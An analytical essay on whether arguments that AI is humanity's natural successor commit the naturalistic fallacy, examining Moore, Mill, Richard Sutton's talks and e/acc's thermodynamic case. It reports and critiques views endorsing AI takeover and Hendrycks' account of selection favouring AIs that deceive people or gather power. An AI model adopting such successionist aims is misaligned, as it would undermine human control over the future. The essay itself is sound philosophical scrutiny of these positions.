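# The appeal to nature in arguments that AI is humanity's natural successor

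## The successor argument and the fallacy it is accused of

The successor argument is a case for letting artificial intelligence (AI) take humanity's place. Its proponents argue that evolution produced humans, that AI is the next step, and that people should therefore welcome the change. Succession here means the passing of power over the future, or of existence itself, from humans to AI systems. A person can predict succession and still dread it, whereas successionism is the view that succession would be good, or at least that people should accept it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has defended a version of successionism in talks. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, bases another version on thermodynamics. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans.

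Critics reply that successionists commit the "naturalistic fallacy", by which they usually mean inferring what is good from what nature does. Many versions of the argument do make that inference, but some don't appeal to nature at all. The phrase also has a technical meaning, and philosophers have disputed the charge in that sense for most of a century.

Written out, the bare argument looks like this:

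1. Evolution produced humans from simpler forms of life.
2. AI is the next step in that process.
3. So humans should welcome AI as their replacement.

Lines 1 and 2 describe the world. The word "should" first appears in line 3, and the earlier lines don't support it without an added value claim, such as "humans should welcome whatever step evolution takes next". This kind of claim is a bridge premise, which connects facts to a conclusion about what is good or right. In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) gives one of the plainest versions of the argument without a bridge premise, in order to reject it. In this version, AI is "the next stage in a natural unfolding", and it would be wrong to hold it back.

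### An old forecast

In a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, within four years of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote that humans were creating their own successors and called for war on the machines. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* recounts, the inhabitants wreck most of their machinery in order to stay human. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, also described machine succession in evolutionary terms, but without Butler's alarm. He laid out four generations of robots, from reptile-level machines in the 2000s to human-level reasoners by 2040, after which humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or, seen another way, transformed itself. Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter" among the machine minds that spread into space. He was more cautious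 about Earth, where he expected voters to deny robots the vote and bind them by law, while the robots' industries paid everyone a pension. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has since argued that humanity is a stepping stone on the universe's way to greater complexity, and that people should be content with that role.

Butler and Moravec agreed about where machine evolution was heading and disagreed about whether to fight it. No fact about evolution separates them.

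### What "fallacy" can mean

David Hume described the missing step in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that writers on morals begin with statements joined by "is" and "is not", then switch without notice to statements joined by "ought". Because "ought" expresses a new relation, he argued, they owe a reason for it, and he could not see how anyone could deduce it from statements of an entirely different kind. Philosophers call this the is–ought gap: no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only say what is. Arguments against AI can have the same gap. "AI will cause suffering, so people should stop it" is incomplete until someone adds that suffering is bad, though hardly anyone notices the omission because that premise is so easy to grant. The successor argument needs a premise such as "Humans should welcome whatever evolution does next", which is much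 harder to grant.

In "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore held that "good" names a simple quality that nobody can define, much as nobody can define yellow. A physicist can say which light vibrations go with yellow, but people who call a lemon yellow do not mean that it gives off those vibrations. Similarly, all good things may share some other property, such as being pleasant, and ethics aims to find out what such properties are. Moore used the term "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that naming such a property defines "good".

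Moore supported this with the open-question argument. If "good" meant "more evolved", then asking whether a more evolved being is good would be asking whether a more evolved being is more evolved, and nobody who understood the words could wonder about that. People do wonder whether more evolved beings are good, so the two expressions differ in meaning. Moore applied the same test to a subtler definition, "what we desire to desire", and got the same result.

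The book's second chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, applies this to Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who tied ethics to evolution. Spencer claimed that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative. On Moore's reading, he had shown only that such conduct is more evolved, and had left out the step from "more evolved" to "better". Moore admitted that Spencer was an imperfect example, because elsewhere Spencer argued that life brings more pleasure than pain and that pleasure is what makes life good, which amounts to stating a bridge premise.

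Moore also pointed out that "survival of the fittest" means survival of the fittest to survive. If the Earth gradually cooled and some species that people think "infinitely lower" outlived them, Darwin's theory would explain that outcome equally well. By the same reasoning, an AI that outlasted humanity would have shown only that it could do so, not that it was better.

The appeal to nature is the claim that something is good because it is natural, or bad because it is unnatural. It is cruder and far more common than the error Moore identified in definitions of "good", and it need not involve a definition at all. John Stuart Mill's essay *On Nature*, published in 1874, distinguishes two principal senses of "nature". In the first, nature is everything that happens, whatever the cause, so a steam engine is as natural as a wild rose. In the second, nature is only what happens without deliberate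 human action. Advice to follow nature is empty in the first sense, because nobody can do anything else, and absurd in the second, because people act in order to change how things would go on their own.

Both a broad and a narrow meaning of "natural" are a problem for the successor argument. If the word covers everything, AI is natural, but so is a treaty that bans it. If it excludes what people make on purpose, AI is not natural. Hume had already considered three senses of the word, in which nature is opposed to miracles, to the unusual and to artifice, and concluded that none of them could distinguish virtue from vice.

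Mill also pointed out that nature kills every living being, often after long torment, and that plague and cholera outdo any poisoner. If people may do one thing because nature does it, he asked, why not the rest? "If not all things, why anything?" T. H. Huxley, the biologist who had been Darwin's best-known defender, made a similar point in a lecture on evolution and ethics in May 1893. He said that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does, because evolution produced the impulses of all of them, and that moral progress comes from combating the "cosmic process", not from imitating it. The Spectator objected the same month that evolution is as much at work in the moral law as in the falcon's beak and wing. That is probably true as history, but it doesn't help the successionist. If a motive gained authority from having evolved, the evolved human wish to survive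 and to see one's children survive would gain it too.

### Replies to Moore

Moore's complaint has fared the worst of these. William Frankena's *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939) gives the classic reply, that the charge begs the question. A philosopher who says that goodness is the same thing as pleasure is mistaken only if goodness is something else, which is the matter in dispute. The critic must therefore show that the definition is wrong before calling it a fallacy.

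The logician A. N. Prior, in a chapter also called *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, held that Moore's argument does not disprove naturalism but does expose naturalists who are inconsistent. They define "good" as some natural quality, then treat the statement that this quality is good as a substantive claim. Some successionists are open to this objection. If "better" just means "later in evolution", their claim that AI will be better than humanity means only that AI will come later.

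Moral naturalists go further than Frankena. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* defines their view as the claim that there are objective moral facts and that these are natural facts. Moral naturalists can accept that "good" and "conducive to flourishing" differ in meaning but hold that both refer to one property, as "water" and "H₂O" refer to one substance. For centuries, "this is water, but is it H₂O?" would also have been an open question. A PhilPapers summary, also titled *The naturalistic fallacy*, lists among the standard replies that Moore showed at most that moral concepts resist definition. Nuccetelli and Seay, in *Does Analytical Moral Naturalism Rest on a Mistake?*, report a consensus that he did not refute every variety of moral naturalism. They write that the accusation of a naturalistic fallacy usually "finds no takers at all", though philosophers often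 still use the open-question argument against naturalists who claim that moral and natural terms have the same meaning.

Part of Moore's argument may survive in another form. According to McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, Moore's most influential defenders argue that naturalists struggle to explain the role moral concepts play in deliberation. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, makes the related argument that knowing what one ought to do, taken as knowledge of a fact, does not settle what to do. If that is right, people could still ask whether to go along with evolution's next step even after a proof that it is good.

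So a successionist can be a moral naturalist without making a logical mistake. But naturalism alone does not identify goodness with coming later in evolution, as the bare argument requires. Someone who thinks goodness is flourishing has no more reason than Moore had to accept that identification. The charge of fallacy therefore succeeds if the bridge premise is missing, because the conclusion then does not follow, or if the premise is false, because the conclusion is then unsupported. (Strictly, a false premise is an error rather than a fallacy, but people in this debate call both fallacies.) The charge fails against a successionist who states a true bridge premise.

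### Four forms of the argument

Successionists have several bridge premises to choose from, and they often switch between them in the middle of a talk or an essay. The plainest form is the argument from nature:

1. Natural processes lead from humans to AI.
2. Whatever natural processes lead to is good.
3. So succession is good.

Line 2 is an appeal to nature, and everything Mill wrote applies to it. The argument from inevitability is different:

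1. Succession will happen whatever people choose.
2. People should accept whatever they cannot prevent.
3. So people should accept succession.

Neither premise mentions what is natural, so the argument does not appeal to nature. Speakers tend to bring nature back in to support line 1 (the inevitability claim), by treating evolution as a law that nobody can break. Moore denied that it is one. He held that natural selection is a law in the sense that given conditions always produce given results, but that the climb from "lower" to "higher" forms was a temporary historical process, and that the same laws would produce decline under other conditions. Line 2 has a different problem because, as Mill remarked, it is pointless to urge people to do what they cannot avoid. If advice to accept succession could affect its timing or form, part of the outcome depends on choice, and people can ask what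 they ought to choose.

The argument from progress has a longer pedigree, running back to Spencer's contemporaries:

1. AI is a later stage of evolution than humanity.
2. Later stages of evolution are better than earlier ones.
3. So AI would be better than humanity, and people should welcome succession.

This too is an appeal to nature if the only ground for line 2 is that evolution moves that way. It need not be. Moore allowed that evolution may in fact have been progress on the whole, or that the more evolved may regularly accompany the better and so serve as a sign of it. Neither claim is fallacious. Both, however, require someone to settle first what "better" consists in, and then to check which differences between earlier and later forms are improvements, a task that Moore called "long and painful". A successionist who had done all that for AI would hardly need evolution any more, and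 could move straight to the argument from value:

1. AI successors would have more of what matters, such as intelligence or happiness, than humans have.
2. People should favour the future that contains more of what matters, whoever has it.
3. So people should welcome succession.

This form of the argument does not depend on what is natural, so its critics have to dispute its premises. The essay in The New Atlantis does so when it warns that what seems good about a machine world in human terms may have nothing to do with what the machines would consider good.

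### Testing the bridge premise

A reader can separate the forms by stating the bridge premise in full, without softening it, and looking for a case where it plainly fails.

Smallpox is a counterexample to "Whatever natural processes lead to is good", since it was natural and the people who eradicated it did right. Extinction is natural too, and has happened to most species that ever lived. Male lions that take over a pride commonly kill the cubs of the males they drove out, which makes the mothers fertile again sooner. This is natural, adaptive and even a kind of succession, but nobody thinks stepfathers should do the same. The tapeworm is a counterexample to "Later stages of evolution are better", since its ancestors lived freely and had a gut. "People should accept whatever they cannot prevent" is a little more plausible, because there is some wisdom in making peace with death. But it does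 not follow that a doctor should stop delaying death, still less hasten it. None of these counterexamples refutes the bridge premise in the argument from value. A counterexample to that premise has to come from ethical cases about whether one may replace people in order to increase the total of good things.

Successionists might avoid the counterexamples by narrowing the premise to say that only evolution toward greater intelligence is good. This excludes smallpox and the tapeworm, but the argument then rests on the value of intelligence rather than on evolution, and it leaves open whether intelligence is good however it comes about. Mill described the same kind of selection, writing that people choose parts of the natural order "according to the speaker's predilections" and treat them as guides to conduct.

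The same test applies to arguments for keeping humans in charge. Stewart's main reason is that a central nervous system lets humans feel pain and love and so grasp the consequences of what they do. This reason concerns something that matters, whether or not he is right that no machine could match it. But he also writes that the universe "has invested more than 3 billion years" in giving humans their unique abilities, as if that were a further reason to keep them in charge. The length of time does not support his case, because the tapeworm took just as long to evolve.

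## Richard Sutton's case for succession to AI

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk in Los Angeles, he calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and adds, "in which case it should be embraced". He is also working toward the future he forecasts. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin 2026) reports that he left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time.

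That sentence derives a "should" from a fact without a premise linking the two. It also conflates the argument from nature ("next big step") with the argument from inevitability. But Sutton has said much more since 2023, and some of his other reasons are better.

### From Toronto to Beijing

At a conference in Toronto in 2023, Sutton argued mainly from fairness. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, proposed treating some AIs as citizens, and called it unethical to keep powerful AIs as slaves, though he made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. He also suggested that AIs confined to an inferior status might one day assert themselves as humanity's "successors", and said that people should not resist their rise. In *AI Succession*, a talk he recorded that summer for a conference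 in Shanghai, he argued that humanity should prepare for succession and not fear it.

By 2025 Sutton had made the universe more prominent in his case. In a lecture at the National University of Singapore that June, he called the outcome of AI development an "unalloyed good", according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). In September he told a Shanghai audience that certain people and organisations stoke the fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He gave the fullest version of his case that same month in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*.

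His bluntest remarks appeared that October in a newspaper essay, which Slashdot excerpted in *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

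He repeated the cosmic argument in Beijing in June 2026, in a debate with the anthropologist Xiang Biao. His remarks in Shanghai a month later were closer to those he had made in Toronto. 中国日报's *图灵奖获得者萨顿：AI如何理解死亡* (2026) reports that he said humans and AI can coexist only if they respect each other.

### Is succession inevitable?

Sutton gave Patel a four-part argument:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world.
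2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Including augmented humans makes the conclusion more likely to be true but also much weaker, because it would hold even if people with enhanced brains took over and AI never replaced humanity. That outcome would relieve many people who dread succession.

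Humanity can restrain a single technology even though it plainly has no unified view of how to run the world. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, though those governments agree on little else. Xiang made a similar point in Beijing, according to the edited transcript in 新经济观澜's *关于AI未来，图灵奖得主萨顿与人文学者项飙的一场激辩* (2026). He expects social strain to become politically unacceptable before AI can replace anyone, forcing governments to step in. He also expects the great powers to draw back somewhat, as they did over nuclear weapons. In late 2026, AI laboratories and the governments of the United States and China were discussing limits of various kinds. Sutton's best answer is that a limit on AI has to hold everywhere and indefinitely, while a developer who ignores it needs to succeed only once. That is a good reason to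 think that limits are fragile, though it does not make them impossible.

The claim that researchers will come to understand intelligence is easier to accept because it has no deadline. 金 (2026) reported in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* that Sutton puts the chance of a deep understanding at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. Succession may not require this understanding, since developers can train a capable system without knowing how it works. Sutton's praise for designed minds, however, assumes that their makers understand them.

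Nobody has found a reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level. Whether developers will go beyond that level depends largely on whether anyone can stop them. People don't build everything they can. For example, thirty years after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, nobody has credibly presented a cloned human baby. The comparison is limited, however, because a human clone would bring its makers little money and no military advantage, while superintelligence could bring both.

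The link between intelligence and power is the weakest part of Sutton's argument. Humans dominate other animals, and intelligence is surely much of the reason, but among humans the link is loose. The physicists who designed the atom bomb did not get to decide how to use it, and Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls such weapons. Following the computer scientist John McCarthy, Sutton defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The rest of that ability includes money, legal standing, weapons and allies, which people could give to an AI or withhold from it. In Toronto, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google objected that there are "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is hard to reconcile with humans having hunted the moa and other large animals to extinction. Still, Sutton's argument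 requires not only that intelligence tends to bring advantages, but that it would overcome whatever precautions people take.

Patel accepted all four claims. Even someone who finds each of them likely should hesitate to call succession "inevitable". If each claim had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 66% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). That forecast would be very alarming, but it would have about a one-in-three chance of being wrong, which leaves good reason to try to influence the outcome.

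In Beijing Sutton made the claim more carefully. He said that humanity chooses the direction of the universe only collectively, that individuals have almost no say in it, and that everyone's separate decisions make succession nearly unavoidable. This leaves open the possibility that people could prevent succession by acting together, as a city can prevent traffic jams by charging drivers to enter at rush hour, even though no single driver can prevent them. Sutton advises against trying to control the outcome because he thinks the attempt would probably backfire. He may be right, but as Mill's remark about urging the unavoidable implies, such advice makes sense only if people have a choice. His plea in Singapore to "resist the calls for centralised control" raises the same difficulty, though he could reply that even a hopeless attempt at control would do harm.

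Even people who build AI can accept with regret the claim that it will inevitably succeed humanity. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who thinks that nobody can now stop superintelligence and that AI will permanently rule humanity, but who told her, "It's not my preferred outcome."

### The point of view of the universe

Sutton forecasts succession and also thinks people should be proud of it, so he needs a reason to think it is good. He told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that working out intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. He then called this reason "human-centric" and asked people to take "the point of view of the universe" instead. In his account, the universe has four ages. It begins as dust, the dust forms stars, and planets around the stars give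 rise to life. Living things are replicators, meaning that they make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. The fourth age, which is now beginning, is the age of design, in which things exist first in a mind and then in the world. Designers understand what they make and can therefore improve it quickly.

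Many animals design a little. In Beijing, Sutton gave the example of chimpanzees, which strip twigs to fish for termites. Humans have taken design much further, and he thinks it reaches its limit when the things designed can themselves design, as AI will. He therefore describes humanity's role in the universe as that of a catalyst, midwife or pioneer.

Xiang disputed the history, arguing that large language models depend on the enormous amount of text that industrial and bureaucratic societies produced, so current AI belongs largely to the age of replication. Sutton would partly agree, since he told Patel that such models mimic people. In that case, the fourth age has barely started, and the systems now spreading are not the ones Sutton admires.

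Even if Sutton's history of the universe is right, it gives no one a reason to act without a further premise, such as "humans should help to bring about the next age of the universe." That premise would also apply to a later age that physicists expect, in which the last stars burn out and the universe goes cold and dark, and nobody would take pride in bringing that about sooner. Sutton could narrow the premise to say that the spread of design is good, but engineers designed nerve gas and understood it well enough to improve it. He seems to value understanding and intelligence, which are reasonable things to value, but they would be just as valuable if the universe had been heading away from them.

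The phrase "the point of view of the universe" comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who used it to mean an impartial view, from which one individual's good matters no more than another's. Sidgwick was weighing the good of beings who can be better or worse off, whereas Sutton uses the phrase to pick out what is most interesting in 14 billion years of history. But things can be interesting only to someone. Sigal Samuel objects along these lines in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). "Value isn't dispensed from some cosmic vantage point," she writes; it is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to themselves. The philosopher Bernard Williams held a similar view. A successionist can accept her first point and reply that future AIs would be valuable to themselves too. That may be true, but it is a claim about the AIs' lives, and the four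 ages don't support it.

### Whoever wins should win

When Samuel interviewed Sutton for the same article, he told her that whoever wins should win. This supplies the premise that the abstract left out. Put together with his forecast, it gives a valid argument:

1. The most intelligent agents will gain power.
2. Whoever gains power should have it.
3. So the most intelligent agents should have power.

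Sutton states his "ought" openly here, so a critic can't accuse him of a hidden jump to it from an "is". The critic has to argue that the second line is false, which is easy, because armies have won wars of conquest that they should have lost. The principle also doesn't specifically favour AI. If governments successfully enforced a ban on superintelligence, they would have won, so by Sutton's principle they should have won, and he could not object to the ban as centralised control.

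The remark can be read more charitably as a claim about fair contests. People do think that whoever wins an election or a chess match should win, because the contest was fair and the participants accepted its rules. This reading would fit Sutton's preference for decentralised cooperation. But it justifies the outcome only by the fairness of the contest, and humanity has never agreed to a contest in which the loser might cease to exist.

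### His better reasons

Sutton's defence is strongest where he doesn't appeal to the universe. He conceded to Patel that succession could bring "bad outcomes", which is much more cautious than his phrase "unalloyed good" three months earlier. He also said that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or as strangers. This is not an appeal to nature, because he does not base kinship on biology.

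Patel replied that kinship would be little reassurance. The Nazis were human, and people would worry about handing power to the next generation if they expected it to be Nazis. The same objection applies to the comparison with children. Parents may not want an off button, but they spend years teaching a child not to hurt people, and few children will ever be in a position to hurt everyone. Patel wanted to give AIs robust values, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that this doesn't stop parents from raising children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton did not really rebut this. He accepted that teaching general principles was reasonable, and said that children always end up with values their grandparents find strange.

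Sutton also argues from humanity's record. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Many people share this value judgment, which involves no appeal to nature. Patel answered with the example of the Bolshevik Revolution, saying that a Russian in the early 1900s could rightly think the tsar was ruling badly and still want to know what kind of change was being proposed. Humanity's poor record shows room for improvement, but Sutton would need evidence about AIs to show that they would do better.

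Sutton's argument from fairness, which he made in Toronto, is stronger. If some AIs have interests of their own, keeping them as slaves may well wrong them, regardless of the course of evolution. But fairness supports sharing the world with AIs as fellow citizens, and citizens are not entitled to replace one another. The same limit applies to Sutton's warning to Patel against the feeling that humans should always have things their way because they were "here first". Arriving first gives humans only a weak claim to the future, but arriving later does not give AIs a better one.

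Sutton opposes centralised control of AI on ordinary political grounds, reasonably worrying that authorities who gain control of it may abuse it. He prefers cooperation among many independent parties, which he called in Singapore "the source of all that is good in the world". This preference is hard to reconcile with his forecast that power will go to the most intelligent agents. If it does, power will become concentrated among them, and weaker parties will have little to offer in return for cooperation.

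Near the end of the interview with Patel, Sutton said it was very important that change be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". Taking this seriously would transform his position, because succession would then be acceptable only if the people it affects agreed to it, and at present a great many of them would refuse. Someone who holds that view should want people to have the power to refuse, which they would give up by following the advice not to resist.

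### Evolution without progress

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, accepts much of Sutton's forecast but sees it as a danger rather than something to welcome. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, even if they have no genes. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many different ones, model later systems on earlier ones, and keep those that do well. Companies that hand more decisions to AI will tend to beat more cautious rivals, which must then follow or disappear. Over many rounds, this favours systems that are good at getting themselves adopted and kept, if necessary by deceiving people or gathering power, whether or not they are good for humans.

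Natural selection sometimes produces altruism, as when animals help their relatives or return favours, and Hendrycks considers whether it might make AIs altruistic towards humans. But AIs would be more closely related to one another than to humans, and returning favours would benefit them only while humans had something to offer.

He also denies that the result would be good in some wider sense that leaves humans out. Selection rewards selfishness and arms races, which harm even the winners. Trees in a forest, for example, grow tall trunks to avoid being shaded by their neighbours. If all of them had stayed short, they would have received about the same light and saved the wood. AIs that had to compete for survival might likewise devote most of their resources to competing, even if they would rather use them for something else. So a successionist who cares about the welfare of AIs also has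 a reason not to leave their development to evolution.

Sutton's own picture of AIs' future includes replicators and parasites, which weakens a reply he could make, that AIs will belong to the age of design, in which they "may not be replicated at all". He told Patel that a digital mind could spawn copies of itself, send them off to learn and then reabsorb them, and that what they brought back might contain viruses or hidden goals that would warp or destroy the original mind. In Singapore he proposed building a world where AIs find it rational to cooperate, a remedy Hendrycks might accept in part. Someone would have to build that world deliberately, preferably before the AIs are in charge.

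## Effective accelerationism and the argument from thermodynamics

Unlike Sutton, who bases his case on the history of the universe, effective accelerationists base theirs on physics. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, co-founded the movement under the name Beff Jezos. In 2022 he and an ally known only as bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of quickly written points. After Forbes revealed his identity in 2023, he defended the ideas at length on the Lex Fridman Podcast, which published the interview as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*.

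Without its asides on markets and regulation, the argument in the notes goes like this:

1. Matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and gives it off as heat.
2. Life does this well, and intelligence does it better.
3. So the universe favours futures with more intelligence, whatever that intelligence is made of.
4. So people should help to bring those futures about sooner.

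The first three lines are meant as descriptions. Verdon and bayeslord initially explain "favors" in terms of probability, which is harmless, since water favours low ground in the same sense. But they later write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", as if the universe wanted the more probable outcome. They introduce an "ought" when they say that one goal of e/acc is to acknowledge this principle and "also help its acceleration". Someone can accept that the principle is true without choosing to help it along, and at that point they give no reason for that choice.

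The argument leads to succession because e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence. Verdon counts himself among the movement's "post-humanists" and thinks intelligence must move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. He was milder with Fridman, telling him that humans will most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside other AIs that have no tie to biology.

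*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) makes the same jump from fact to value with the word "imperatives". It rejects any halt to the growth of computing because it counts that growth among the universe's "physical imperatives". But physical imperatives happen whether or not anyone approves, unlike moral imperatives, which people ought to follow but may not.

### What England's inequality says

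According to the second law of thermodynamics, energy tends to spread out. Hot coffee cools to the temperature of the room and never heats up by itself, because there are vastly more ways for the energy to be spread throughout the room than concentrated in the cup. Entropy measures how spread out the energy is. Free energy is the part of the energy that can still do work. A hot cup of coffee could drive a tiny engine until it cooled to room temperature.

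Living things stay orderly by using up free energy and increasing the entropy of their surroundings. Quanta Magazine's *A New Physics Theory of Life* (2014) gives the example of a plant, which absorbs concentrated sunlight, builds sugars with it and gives off much less concentrated infrared light. Total entropy rises even though the plant keeps its structure, so life doesn't break the second law of thermodynamics.

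The notes cite Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, worked out how much entropy something must produce in order to copy itself. He started from results of the late 1990s by Gavin Crooks and Chris Jarzynski, which connect the entropy a process produces to how much likelier it is to run forwards than backwards. One bacterium readily becomes two, but two practically never turn back into one bacterium and some food. England showed that this one-sidedness has a minimum cost:

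$$\beta\,\Delta q + \Delta s_{\text{int}} \;\ge\; \ln\frac{g}{\delta}$$

- $\Delta q$ is the average heat released into the surroundings when one replicator makes one copy of itself.
- $\beta$ is 1 divided by the temperature, in units that convert heat into entropy.
- $\Delta s_{\text{int}}$ is the change in entropy inside the system, which includes the replicator's food.
- $g$ is the rate at which each replicator makes copies.
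- $\delta$ is the rate at which a new copy falls back into the exact ingredients it came from.
- $\ln$ is the natural logarithm.

The left side is the total entropy that one act of copying produces. If a replicator makes copies a thousand times faster than they revert to their ingredients, that total must be at least ln 1000, or about 6.9.

England applied the inequality to an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and takes about four years to break down. The molecule must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole when it copies itself, and experiments suggest that it releases about 10. DNA lasts far longer, so copying it by the same reaction at the same speed would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction supplies. He estimated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* releases less than six times the minimum heat when it divides.

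The sign "≥" matters most for e/acc, because it sets a minimum. A car needs at least a certain amount of fuel to cross a country, but it doesn't follow that drivers burn as much as they can. England found that, other things being equal, a replicator that releases more heat has the potential to grow faster, and this is the part of his paper closest to the notes. He also found that a replicator can raise its potential growth rate by being simpler or by falling apart more easily, so RNA's fragility could be an advantage over DNA. The inequality would also allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster without releasing more heat. None of this implies a drive towards "greater and smarter civilizations", as the notes put it.

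Even England's minimum for the entropy produced by replication is disputed. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (Ruelle, 2015) rederives his general relation by another route and judges that it rests on "serious physical ideas", but says the biological discussion needs more scrutiny. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) accepts England's general method but argues that he misapplied it to replicators. England's $\delta$ is the rate at which a copy turns back into its original ingredients, whereas real replicators usually decay into something else. A dead bacterium, for example, does not turn back into fresh broth and oxygen. Copying and decay are then separate processes, and no general law connects their rates. When Kolchinsky put the actual death rate of *E. coli* into the inequality, the minimum was about 50 billion times smaller than the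 entropy the bacterium produces, which makes it useless as a constraint.

### The wider theory

Line 1 of the e/acc argument depends less on this inequality than on England's broader hypothesis of dissipation-driven adaptation. England proposed that groups of atoms driven by an outside source of energy often restructure themselves to absorb and dissipate more of it, and that life may have begun this way. In 2014 Quanta Magazine reported that scientists generally considered his mathematics valid and his interpretation unproven. Alexander Grosberg, a physicist at New York University, called the work "a very brave and very important step", while the Harvard chemist Eugene Shakhnovich called it "extremely speculative".

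Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* describes computer simulations that gave the theory some support in 2017. England and Jordan Horowitz simulated a soup of 25 chemicals in which an outside energy source boosted some of the reactions. The soup often settled into equilibrium. But it was four times more likely than chance would predict to reach rare states of intense activity, in which it drew nearly as much energy as possible from its environment.

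That result is striking for a simple system, but it is far from a law about civilisations. The physicist Sara Walker pointed out that Jupiter's Great Red Spot also dissipates energy and has lasted for centuries without becoming anything like a living thing. In her view, life is different because it processes information. Shakhnovich, England's former undergraduate supervisor, called any claim about biology "pure and shameless speculations". England himself said he wasn't claiming that his results showed where life came from. Verdon and bayeslord treat England's hypothesis as settled, though he offers it with far more caution, and they extend it to capitalism.

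### Why entropy is a poor goal

Even if the notes were right about the physics, line 4 would still need a bridge premise, most obviously that people should help to produce entropy. A forest fire does that very well, releasing in hours the energy that trees took a century to store. A defender could reply that a living forest dissipates more in the long run. But in the very long run the second law leads to equilibrium, where entropy is at its maximum, energy is evenly spread, no free energy remains and nothing can live. A box of dispersed gas has more entropy than any animal that could be made from the same atoms, and once gravity is taken into account, a black hole has more still.

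Verdon doesn't want the universe to end in "heat death". He told Fridman that a very advanced civilisation might engineer black holes that pass information to new universes, so that something survives the end of this one. Whether or not this is possible, it is a plan to avoid the outcome that the second law predicts, so he must value something other than entropy.

Other quantities from physics and computer science don't work much better as goals to maximize. One standard measure of complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could produce a given object. By that measure, a screen of random static is more complex than any film of the same size, because no short program can generate it. Low entropy fails at the opposite extreme, since a perfect crystal near absolute zero has almost no entropy. Intelligence avoids a similarly absurd maximum partly because there is no agreed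 formula for it. A defender can fairly say that e/acc never meant to maximize any single quantity, but then something else has to determine how much is enough.

A commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body should return to the ecosystem. The doctor may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that is no reason to let her die. An accelerationist can answer that e/acc endorses only the growth of life and intelligence, not everything nature does. This answer avoids the conclusion that the woman should be left to die, but only by choosing which parts of nature to follow, which is the kind of selection Mill described.

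The argument also raises the question of why a law of physics would need a movement to support it. Verdon's answer to Fridman was that the law works "statistically" and that believing in a better future makes it more likely. This is coherent, but it gives up the claim that the outcome is inevitable, because regulation could also change an outcome that depends on what people believe.

### Verdon's replies

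Some of Verdon's replies predict what will win. He told Fridman that, "just from like physical principles", the world will converge on whatever configuration leads to maximal growth, so people can either join the acceleration or "get left behind" and return to the forest. This supplies a bridge premise of sorts, that people should avoid being on the losing side, but the premise appeals to self-interest rather than to nature. It also gives people a reason to accelerate only if accelerating saves them, which it wouldn't if AI displaced those who build it along with those who don't. The fastest growth doesn't always last, either. England notes that the bacteria in his sealed broth will eventually have "overgrown their container, starved, perished, and disintegrated".

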